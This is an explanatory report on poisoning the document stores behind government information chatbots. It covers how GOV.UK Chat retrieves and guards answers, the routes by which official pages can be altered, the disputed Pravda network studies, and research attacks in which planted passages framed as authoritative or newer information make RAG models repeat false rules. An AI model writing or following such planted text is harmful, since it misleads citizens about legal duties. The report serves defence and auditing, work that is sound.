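# Poisoned knowledge bases in government information chatbots: how legal content is manipulated, detected and audited

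## How a government chatbot answers from official documents

A government information chatbot answers citizens' questions about tax, benefits, permits and other public rules in ordinary language. Many of these chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages from a store of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The store and its search index together form the knowledge base. An agency can change the chatbot's answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model, and so can anyone else who gets a document into the store. Knowledge-base poisoning means deliberately adding or altering stored documents so that the chatbot gives a false answer. A citizen who trusts that answer may miss a deadline or fail to claim a benefit.

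Governments have adopted these chatbots quickly. Portugal opened an assistant on its gov.pt portal in January 2025, and the United Kingdom launched GOV.UK Chat in its mobile app in May 2026. Singapore was testing a chatbot by August, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), and the United States launched America.gov in September.

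Official figures give only a rough idea of how many chatbots US federal agencies use. Eleven agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI for 2023 and 282 for 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. About 15 percent of the 282, or some 42, were classed as "government services", a category that includes document translation and image tagging as well as chatbots. More than half of the 282 were still being planned, bought or developed. Public lists are also incomplete. In June 2025 the US tax agency, the IRS, had 126 active AI applications of all kinds, and 65 of them were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

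### One question through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK is the British government's main website. This section uses its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, as an example because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, has published more about how its chatbot works than most operators do. Much of the work of answering a question happens before a user asks it. GDS's own example of a question is "How do I apply for a UTR?", where a UTR is the number that identifies a taxpayer.

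When a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing system puts a copy on a message queue, and a program reads the queue and updates the search index, according to GDS's *govuk-chat: Message Queue consumption*. The program first checks whether the index already holds a newer copy, because messages can arrive out of order. It then checks that the page is in English, has not been withdrawn and is in a format Chat supports. If any of these is not true, the program deletes whatever the index held for that address.

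GDS also filters pages by their metadata, which is recorded information such as document type. GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official record of the system, gives the filter's main purpose as excluding personal data and its second as excluding content unsuited to a chatbot. A single configuration file determines which document types are included, according to *govuk-chat: Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* (2026). None of these steps tests whether a page states the rule correctly, and Chat relies on the department that published the page for that.

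Next the program splits the page at its headings into chunks, short sections that the index stores and retrieves as single units. A page about UTRs would have one chunk for each headed part. This lets an answer link to the exact part of the page it came from, which *govuk-chat: 6. Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) gives as one reason for keeping the developers' own chunking method. An Amazon model called Titan then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

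When the user submits the question, simple pattern matching rejects it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model checks for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into producing something it should refuse. The model also sorts questions by intent, separating greetings and requests for advice from questions that GOV.UK content can answer. The UTR question belongs in the last group.

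Titan converts the question into an embedding too, and the index returns the k chunks whose embeddings are nearest to it, a method called k-nearest-neighbour search. Nearness measures similarity in meaning, so a passage with the wrong instructions for getting a UTR can be as near to the question as a passage with the right ones.

GOV.UK Chat then ranks the results a second time. GDS reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that more current and relevant types of page rank higher (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The weight depends on the page's label, so a mislabelled page would get the wrong weight.

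The chatbot sends the top chunks to the language model along with the question. In the version GDS documented in October 2025, the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each chunk comes with a description of its page and the headings above it, so that a passage headed "Exceptions" stays linked to the rule it qualifies. GDS instructs the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.

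Before the user sees the draft answer, another model call checks it against a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any it breaks. GDS's developers call these checks guardrails. *govuk-chat: GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026) gives personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric as examples of what they cover. A wrong deadline written in ordinary official language would break none of those rules. The guardrails did well against jailbreaks, and all 508 attempts that users made in two public pilots failed. But those attacks came in users' questions, so the result doesn't show whether the guardrails would catch false text retrieved from the document store.

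The user then gets the answer with links to the pages behind it, on average 10.7 seconds after asking.

Retrieved passages affect the quality of a chatbot's answers. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, ran the same Portuguese language models with and without retrieval from the pages of gov.pt. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with a reference answer. On plainly worded questions, retrieval raised the larger model's average from 3.53 to 4.14 and the smaller model's from 2.56 to 2.84. Agencies use RAG for this gain, but it also means that a false passage influences the answer, and a model that follows its sources closely will repeat the falsehood.

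### What the store holds

GDS has given several figures for the size of the store, but they don't all measure the same thing. According to GDS, the website has over 700,000 pages, of which about 100,000 remain after filtering. These remaining pages are split into roughly 700,000 chunks, or seven per page. In its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS gave the figure as "80,000 pages of guidance". In the engineering post the next day, it described guidance across "hundreds of thousands of pages", which fits the unfiltered website much better than the store. A fair working figure is 80,000 to 100,000 pages, changing daily.

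The store is closed, meaning that everything in it comes through one official publishing system. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025), Chat does not search other government websites, such as the national statistics office's, or departments' online services. The store also excludes the tax authority's internal manuals, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes. These exclusions leave Chat unable to answer some questions, but they allow GDS to say where every passage came from.

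The assistant on gov.pt works on a similar principle, but it is harder to tell exactly what content it draws on. A large technology firm runs the assistant, which retrieves from the portal's own pages on more than 2,300 public services. When Branco and colleagues collected those pages for their own system, they left out those that consisted only of a frame showing a page from another domain. It is unclear whether the official assistant also excludes them, because the researchers could obtain almost no technical information about it. This matters to an inspector because whoever controls the outside page controls what appears in the frame.

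America.gov has an even wider range, drawing on more than 29,000 official sources and letting users upload PDF files, as Oberoi reported in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026). Its slogan says it turns "29,000 websites into one", as Scribner quoted in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026). These sources may all be official, but they will have many different editors and publishing systems, and the chatbot can be no more reliable on a subject than the source it uses. Uploaded files add text that no agency has approved, though any damage is limited to one conversation if the service keeps the file there. If an operator also indexed a vendor's summaries of the law or pages from the open web, people with no official role could write what the chatbot retrieves for everyone.

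### Statutes, regulations and guidance

A store that holds only official documents can still mix texts of very different legal weight. A statute is a law passed by a parliament or other legislature. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a minister or agency makes under powers granted by a statute, and it often sets thresholds and deadlines. Guidance is an agency's explanation of the law. It can be wrong, and it is usually not binding in the way the law is.

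Amendments make it harder for a chatbot to find the current version of a rule. An amendment is a law that changes another law. It may only replace one figure in one subsection, so it can be nearly impossible to understand on its own. Editors therefore produce consolidated texts, which incorporate the amendments into the original law. Each consolidated text is correct for a particular period and goes out of date with the next amendment. The old and new versions of a rule cover the same subject in almost the same words, so their embeddings will be close together, and a search by meaning alone has little basis for distinguishing them.

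GOV.UK Chat avoids much of this by relying on guidance. The drawback is that its store does not normally contain the text that legally settles a question. British statutes and regulations are on a separate website, legislation.gov.uk. A citizen who follows the chatbot's link to check an answer arrives at the guidance, and if the guidance is wrong, the check will seem to confirm the wrong answer.

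Very small differences in these texts can create or remove a duty. One example, from Tax Adviser, is the winter fuel payment, a British benefit for pensioners that some recipients must repay, depending on their total taxable income. If "total taxable income" were changed to "pension income", someone with a pension of £33,000 and rent from a flat might think they could keep money they owe. The chatbot made much the same mistake in a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, with no attacker involved. Changing a number can also matter. At the time of that test, savings income of £10,000 was one of the triggers for a tax return, so £5,000 of bank interest did not by itself require one. With a threshold of £1,000, it would have. In both examples, the rest of the department's passage could stay unchanged.

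### Four causes of a wrong answer

If a chatbot gives a citizen the wrong savings threshold, the error could have four causes, and each needs a different repair.

The model may have invented the figure, in which case the figure appears in none of the passages the model received. This is usually called hallucination, which GDS explains to users in *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) as confidently providing false information.

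A chatbot can also give a misleading answer from accurate passages when retrieval is incomplete. The search may miss the right passage in the knowledge base, or fetch a general rule without its exception.

Third, the document may be outdated, with a threshold that was correct until the law changed. This can happen even in a closed store with automatic updates. When GOV.UK Chat's indexing program meets an error that its developers did not anticipate, it discards the update and does not try again, on the assumption that someone must fix the code first. Until they do, the index could keep serving the old text.

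Finally, someone may have manipulated the document. As with an outdated document, the search and the model both work correctly, but the document itself contains false information.

An investigator who has the retrieved passages can quickly recognise an invented figure, and can find a retrieval failure by searching the store for the passage that should have come up. GDS keeps questions, answers and details of the model's individual responses for 12 months, so an inquiry can start with those records. Telling an outdated document from a manipulated one is harder. If the stored figure matches an earlier version of the law, the document is probably outdated, though an attacker could have restored a superseded page. If the figure matches no version, either someone tampered with the page or the official who wrote it made a mistake. An investigator needs a record of who changed the page and when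 to distinguish these cases, because the wording alone is not enough.

### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

Anyone looking for manipulation has to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes, which are fairly common. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy across all topics rose from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent at the latest. Subject experts and automated tools applied a strict test, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS adds that inaccurate answers often addressed only some parts of a question, so a good share of the remaining 10 percent are omissions rather than falsehoods. A smaller test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, on tax questions only, indicated lower reliability.

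GDS does not specify in its post whether the 90 percent covers all questions or only those that Chat answered. Chat answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. Clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when nothing has been poisoned, counts a refusal as wrong. If the 90 percent covers only answered questions, clean accuracy would be 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79 percent.

The only measurement of the gov.pt assistant comes from outside and uses a different scale. Branco and colleagues typed their test questions into the assistant by hand in October 2025, and it averaged 4.02 out of 5 on plainly worded questions and 4.01 on wordier ones. Their own system scored about the same, but it gave no useful answer to 6 percent of the questions it should have handled because it wrongly classed them as outside its subject. An operator looking for sabotage will also find many failures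 like these that nobody caused deliberately.

A poisoned passage could spoil dozens of answers without noticeably changing a chatbot's overall accuracy score. In the seven weeks after its soft launch, GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same level of performance as in the pilot. If one answer in ten were flawed, that would mean up to 1,500 flawed answers. If a poisoned passage about a single tax threshold spoiled 30 more, the overall accuracy score would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. In its app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, and a score of 90 percent from a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way.

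## Who could alter the documents, and by which routes

An investigator who suspects tampering needs to know who could have changed the page. A threat model, written in advance, lists the people who could attack a system, what each could reach and what each would gain. The simplest way to write one for a chatbot is to work backwards from the search index. For each kind of document in the store, the writer picks a chunk, finds the file or page it came from, and lists everyone who could have changed that source before the indexing program read it.

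The list should also note how broad an effect each attacker would want. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on a fixed set of questions, known to the attacker beforehand, from attacks on a whole subject. A group that wants taxpayers to misread a threshold has to target the whole subject, because it can't predict how each taxpayer will word the question. Of the 56 papers on defences in the survey, only two dealt mainly with attacks on a whole subject.

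### Routes into the store

Few document stores are open to every route in the table below, so an operator can cross out the routes that don't apply and name who could use each of the others.

| Route | Access needed | Trace left | First control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments on official sites | A comment form or a mass-mailing service | Sender's address, time and other metadata | Keep comment files out of the index |
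| Files uploaded to official sites | A public upload form | IP address and time in the server log, sometimes with no completed form to match | Hold public uploads in a private folder until staff approve them |
| Crawled outside pages | Control of any page the crawler visits | Web address, crawl date and saved copy | Crawl only named pages on an approved list |
| Contractors' content systems | A contractor's login, or a flaw in a product that many agencies share | Logs that the contractor holds | Secure access to those logs in the contract, with a list of who can publish |
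| Translated or summarised copies | Control of the copy, or of the tool that makes it | A difference between copy and original | Link each copy to its original and compare figures and conditions |
| Hidden text in files | The ability to submit or edit a file | Indexed text that a reader can't see on the page | Compare the extracted text with the page as displayed |
| Staff accounts | A publishing login, the attacker's own or a stolen one | Edit history under that account | Require a second person to approve changes |
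| Guidance changed after lobbying | Meetings and consultations, often open to anyone | Consultation file and change note | Check the guidance against the statute or regulation |

An operator can add stronger checks later, such as digital signatures, but most of these need only ordinary publishing discipline.

File uploads are the route with the most evidence. In November 2025, PDFs with titles such as "Get Free Cash App Money in 2025" appeared on the Kansas attorney general's website, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025). The office declined to explain how they got there. At least 38 US government sites were similarly affected around that time, according to SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites*. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams*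 reports that one affected site was Reginfo.gov, a federal website about regulation. A legal chatbot's developer might well put that domain on a list of approved sources, so such lists should name particular pages or folders rather than whole domains.

Agencies gave different explanations for the files. Officials in Washington State suspected tools that accepted uploads, such as a group calendar at the veterans' department, which blocked 10 IP addresses. California's Secretary of State described an attack on a portal for submitting documents. Nevada's transport department pointed to Granicus, a company that supplies web tools to more than 5,500 government organisations, although some of the affected sites don't use its tools. A flaw in such a widely used product would expose many agencies at once, and the supplier's logs would contain the best evidence.

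*Threat Actors Use File Upload Bugs to Distribute Fake Support Numbers* (Jawa, 2025) describes a bug in some web forms built with Drupal, a common system for running websites. The form keeps an uploaded file even if the visitor never submits the form, so staff who review submissions never see the file. According to The Drop Times' *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains*, Drupal's security team warned in 2016 about sites that let untrusted visitors upload files to public folders. The usual remedy is to put such files in private storage and search the public folders for anything unexpected.

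For *Adult Supervision*, the security company UpGuard looked for government and education domains in copyright complaints that adult performers had sent to Google. It found 496 government domains and 1,303 education domains in complaints from between 2011 and May 2026. A complaint is a sign that a site was tampered with, but not proof. The number of government domains named rose from 18 in 2020 to 183 in 2025, partly because far more performers were filing complaints by then, which improved detection.

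Hidden text and altered copies can get past a careful reviewer. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit that hides text when a program loads documents, so a person could read and approve a page without seeing all the words it adds to the knowledge base. Changes to a translation may also go unnoticed, because the official who approved the original may not be able to read the translated version. GOV.UK Chat avoids this problem by accepting only English pages.

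Most outsiders cannot alter a closed store like GOV.UK Chat's, so staff accounts are a more important route. An attacker would need only one login with the right to edit a department's pages, because the indexing program automatically picks up each published change.

### Industry campaigns and fake comments

Industry groups have a motive because a rule can cost them money, and their best-documented methods involve public comments. US regulators generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and often publish the replies on an official website.

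The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found 18 million of them to be fake. Fakes came from both sides, and a single college student apparently sent about 7.7 million. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced another 8.5 million. The coalition's contractors were supposed to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards.

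According to internal documents reported by Fortune (2021), the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). Three had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, and investigators attributed a million more fake comments in other rulemakings to this kind of fraud (Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*). In a threat model, the group with the motive may therefore be separate from the people who do the forging, and may not know that it has paid for forgeries.

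A more recent case may have involved AI. In June 2025 the air pollution regulator for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote it had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the Los Angeles Times. Planning Magazine reported that the regulator's staff grew suspicious of the language patterns and metadata and contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three said they had not written to the regulator. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*).

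The evidence in the Los Angeles Times story does not fully support its headline. The regulator said that five replies were too few to support a conclusion, and the newspaper could not establish how the campaign had used AI. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had helped real residents contact the board. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

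The people behind these comments wanted to influence a vote and probably gave no thought to chatbots. The danger arises when an operator indexes everything on a regulator's website, including the comment file. At the California meeting, some people called the proposal a mandate, although it would have left consumers free to buy gas appliances. If thousands of written comments had repeated that mistake, a search for the rule could have returned far more passages with the mistake than without it.

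*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that alarm over the FCC comments is "over-wrought" and rests on a misunderstanding of the purpose of the comment process, though agencies should still weed out fakes. An agency has to consider the arguments people raise, not count votes, so a million copies of one argument should count for little more than one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, because each copy in its index is another passage that can match a question.

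### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Trying to change a rule, or how people read it, is lawful and often useful. Suppose a regulation allows a deduction for "a home office" without saying whether a tenant's spare room qualifies. A tenants' association publishes a paper arguing that it does. The tax agency disagrees, and no court has ruled. Publishing the paper is not poisoning, even if the association's reading turns out to be wrong, because the reading is arguable.

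The association would be poisoning the store if it got its paper in under the agency's name, because the document would then misstate who wrote it. Changing the deduction from £500 to £5,000 in a copy of the regulation would also be poisoning, because the copy would misstate the rule. An operator can check a document's authorship and text without deciding whose legal argument is better. If the store includes papers by outside groups, each one needs a label that names its author and says it has no legal force.

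Guidance changed by lobbying is harder to handle. If the association persuades the agency to rewrite its guidance, the new page is genuine and the chatbot should reflect it, even if the persuasion involved forged comments. Forging comments in a consultation is a serious wrong, but a chatbot team has no authority to set official guidance aside. Critics who think the guidance departs from the statute can go to court or to the legislature. The team can tell the agency's lawyers about the conflict and, where the statute is clear, have the chatbot show the statute next to the guidance.

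### Movements, scammers and insiders

Some movements spread legal theories that courts have repeatedly rejected. Tax protesters claim that paying income tax is voluntary, and "sovereign citizens" claim that ordinary laws don't bind them unless they consent. Many adherents act from conviction, though some promoters sell courses and document kits. Their documents quote real statutes and use legal language, so a filter for off-topic material would probably let them through. Adherents also file documents with courts and public registries, so their text can end up on official websites. It is unknown whether any of it has reached a government chatbot's knowledge base.

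Scammers have already found the open upload forms. They want money and care mostly about a site's reputation with search engines, but a group that wanted to manipulate legal content could use the same forms.

Insiders include employees, contractors and anyone who has stolen a login from them. Their motive might be a grievance, payment or sympathy with one of the groups above. They need the least effort of anyone on the list to alter a document. If they change one figure in a page they normally edit, the record looks like routine work. The threat model includes them because of their access rather than known cases, but requiring a second approver adds little work and also catches honest mistakes.

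### The Pravda network dispute

State-linked groups have tried for years to influence what people read online, and some now seem to be targeting chatbots. The main example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures. Researchers disagree about how well it works, and their disagreement is directly relevant to obscure regulations.

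NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025), analysts put 15 false claims to 10 chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 48 percent debunked the claim and 18 percent gave no real answer. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on the network's sites. By the report's estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, while one of its English-language sites drew only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard takes this as a sign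 that the articles are meant for search engines and chatbots.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Misinformation Review, reached a very different figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) linked to Pravda sites, and just four of those used the link to back up a falsehood.

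Much of the gap comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and some of these included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. According to *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), NewsGuard later told journalists that the neutral and leading prompts alone drew wrong answers in about 16 percent of cases. The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Someone asking about a parking permit isn't trying to trick the chatbot, so the lower figures are the better guide for a public service.

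The teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard describes "grooming", in which a network floods the web so that its claims end up in chatbots' training data or search results. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects with little reliable material to find. All 34 of the Pravda links they found came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from prompts the team had matched to details found only in Pravda stories. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

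This pattern is good evidence that gaps matter, but it doesn't show that the flooding is harmless. If a chatbot finds only one page on a subject, someone may have put that page there for it to find. Lawfare has described gaps and flooding as working together, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create gaps deliberately. They also acknowledge that they used few prompts and did not test other explanations directly.

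Later results vary in much the same way. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), each of two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70 percent of its answers about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six of them supported claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions (InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026)). But Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies suggested, and least of all on general questions about Ukraine. The highest figure comes from the subjects with the least coverage, but these studies define a bad answer differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

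Many regulations get little coverage. A county's permit fee exemption, for example, may appear on one official page, or only in the regulation itself. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single page could fill such a gap. They set up 56 of these gaps, called data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page turned up in 31 percent of answers, and in 42 percent when they excluded the least visible websites. The chatbots attached a warning to only 27 percent of the planted content they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

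A closed store can also have voids, which are topics people ask about that no official passage in the store covers. A single planted passage on such a topic would have nothing to contradict it. Two of the situations that Guerra and colleagues describe for the web have close equivalents in government. A void can open just after a law changes, before the department has rewritten its guidance, or when people keep using a benefit's old name after the official pages have dropped it. An operator can find many of these voids by logging questions for which the search returns no close official match. The agency can then publish a page on the subject, or the chatbot can decline to answer until that page exists.

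### What is known about real incidents

There is no publicly known case of an organised group poisoning a government chatbot's own store.

The closest cases involve general chatbots that search the web. In July 2025 the security company ZeroFox found PDFs with fake customer service numbers on several university sites and on the site of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. It reported in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* that chatbots were treating the numbers as legitimate, and suggested that the official web addresses were part of the reason. Another security company, Aurascape, described similar planted files in a Business Wire statement that December. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the services that gave out scam numbers. ZeroFox gives no rate, so it's unclear how often this happens. These cases show false text going from an official website into a chatbot's answer,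 but nobody has documented the same thing happening with a false statement of law in an agency's own chatbot.

Known failures of government chatbots have had more ordinary causes than tampering. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, reviewed 52 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. They also describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, which contradicted the city's own policies on basic subjects and could have led users to break the law. They mention no attacker, and attribute such errors to models misstating their sources or making things up.

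Experiments have repeatedly shown that a document store can be deliberately poisoned. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes 42 papers on attacks that work mainly by planting material before retrieval, but only four that propose defences that work mainly by protecting the store. Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can already get a document into the store. For a government service, that is often the hardest step, and it depends on the routes in the table.

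The threat to government chatbots is inferred from separate pieces of evidence. Industry campaigns have had the motive and the money to flood an official process, scammers have put files on official sites, and researchers have shown that a planted passage can change an answer. Nobody has been caught doing all of this to one agency's chatbot. That is weak reassurance, because staff without a record of edits could correct a poisoned page thinking it was an ordinary mistake.

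## How a false reading of a rule comes to be retrieved and repeated

A false document in the knowledge base has no effect until someone asks a question on its subject. It then changes the answer only if the search returns it among the passages sent to the model and the model follows it instead of the correct passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An operator can stop the attack by reliably preventing either one.

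### The two conditions

Formally, let D be the documents in the store and Γ the texts that the attacker adds. For a question Q, the search returns E(Q; D ∪ Γ), the k passages in the combined store that lie closest to Q. The model writes its answer from the question and those passages. If the attacker wants the answer R, the attack works when

LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

An attacker usually has several questions in mind, each with its own false answer. The attack success rate is the share of these targeted questions to which the chatbot gives the attacker's answer. For M questions it is

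(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the chatbot gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker chooses Γ to make this number as large as possible. Γ is also the only thing the attacker controls, so the attack needs no access to the model, the search system or the documents already in the store.

Even in a store of 700,000 chunks, a planted passage competes for retrieval only with passages on the same narrow subject. An obscure rule may have very few of these, so the retrieval condition can be easier to meet than the size of the store suggests.

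Zou and colleagues also tested texts built for only one of the two conditions. They used Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people had typed into Google, planted five texts for each question and had the search return five passages. Texts that only resembled the question took all five places but produced the attacker's answer just 3 percent of the time. Texts that made the false claim without being tailored to the question took about half the places and succeeded 69 percent of the time. Texts built for both conditions succeeded 97 percent of the time.

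### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time against Google's PaLM 2 model, across three public question sets with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The common claim that five documents can poison a chatbot about 90 percent of the time comes from these results. They were obtained with an older generation of models, in a setting that favoured the attacker. Five texts were planted and the system retrieved only five, so the model often had no correct passage to read.

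Later researchers asked what an attacker could do with one document, which is closer to the position of someone who has found a single open upload form or stolen one login. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why a lone false document tends to fail. Models are more likely to give an answer that several passages share, or one that agrees with what they learned in training. To counter the first tendency, the researchers wrote a document that covered every element of the question and the links between them. To counter the second, they added signs of official authority and recent dates. The attack averaged 78 to 87 percent success on the same three question sets.

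The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also relied on recency, using a single text that presented the correct answer as out of date. It succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, compared with 52 to 83 percent for the PoisonedRAG method when limited to one text. Adding more correct passages reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69 to 14 percent, but reduced the newer attack's rate only from 97 to 80 percent. This is likely because more copies of the old answer don't refute a claim that the answer has changed.

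Stronger models resist single-document attacks better, but how much better depends on the kind of attack. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five kinds on four cheaper models and four stronger ones, including GPT-5.5. All five succeeded less often on the stronger models. The success rate fell from 84 to 53 percent for a document that named the correct answer and denied it, but only from 77 to 65 percent for one that presented the false answer as newer information. This second kind was the most successful of the five against the stronger models, and on GPT-5.5 it succeeded 69 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the question set. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li suggest that a model can check a familiar answer from memory, but can't check whether something changed after its training ended.

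A planted document doesn't need to be the top search result to change a chatbot's answer. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that told a story of how an accepted answer came to be replaced. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for only 47 percent of questions, compared with 90 percent for a one-document version of PoisonedRAG. Yet the ToxicRAG attack succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time, and PoisonedRAG 30 to 46 percent. The models were small, the store held little more than 100 genuine passages, and the ranking figure counts any planted document, including one meant for a different question. Still, Zhurekbay and colleagues found something similar with two small models. When they moved their planted document through each of the five positions in the models' input, its success rate varied by no more than four percentage points. An operator who sees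 the official page at the top of the results therefore can't assume that the model based its answer on that page.

In most of these tests, the researchers asked exactly the question that the attacker had prepared for. Citizens word their questions in many ways, but the evidence suggests that this makes the attack only slightly harder. When Zhang and colleagues had a model reword each question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 91 percent, although it fell further on one of the other datasets.

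### A test on building regulations

Trivia questions are a poor substitute for rules that people must follow. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), tested a system much closer to a government chatbot. Its knowledge base held a merged edition of the Approved Documents, which are the British government's guidance on meeting the building regulations, and a government manual to the regulations. LightRAG, an open-source RAG system, split these two long documents into 850 chunks, and one of DeepSeek's Flash models wrote the answers.

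The thesis has 150 questions, each tied to a particular paragraph or table. Most ask for a quantity, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 directly concern life safety. Each question had a false value, which usually made the requirement looser or stricter. The hypothetical attacker could add documents but couldn't change the model, the settings or anything already in the store. A language model wrote the planted passages in the style of the official text.

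Yingyan He registered ten hypotheses, with their tests and pass marks, before running any attack, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Yingyan He poisoned the two halves of the question set, 75 questions each, separately. The chatbot answered every question three times because its answers varied.

An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it contained the false value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal. The thesis also measures disruption, the loss of the correct value from an answer, whatever replaces it. The ranges below cover the two halves.

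| Planted passages per question | False value replaced the true one | Correct value missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11–16% | 34–40% |
| 3 | 15–17% | 46–49% |
| 5 | 22–27% | 60–62% |

The attacker easily met the retrieval condition. With one planted passage per question, every answer cited it. Additional passages raised the planted share of the cited references from about 22 to 42 percent, but the number of genuine references also grew, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer. Because the model usually had the correct text as well, the generation condition limited the attack.

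The disruption column is the more worrying one for a public service. With a clean store, only 6 of 444 answers lacked every correct value, so the attack caused nearly all of the disruption. At five passages, more than half of the disrupted answers didn't contain the attacker's value either. An attacker trying to mislead builders about that one figure would count those answers as failures, but they would still leave a builder without the correct figure.

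On the registered test, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22 percent), well above the pass mark of 10 percent. It counted as a success when at least two of the three answers gave the false value. At five passages, 19 questions produced the false value every time, 93 never did, and 38 did so once or twice. An inspector who asked one of those 38 questions only once could easily miss the false value.

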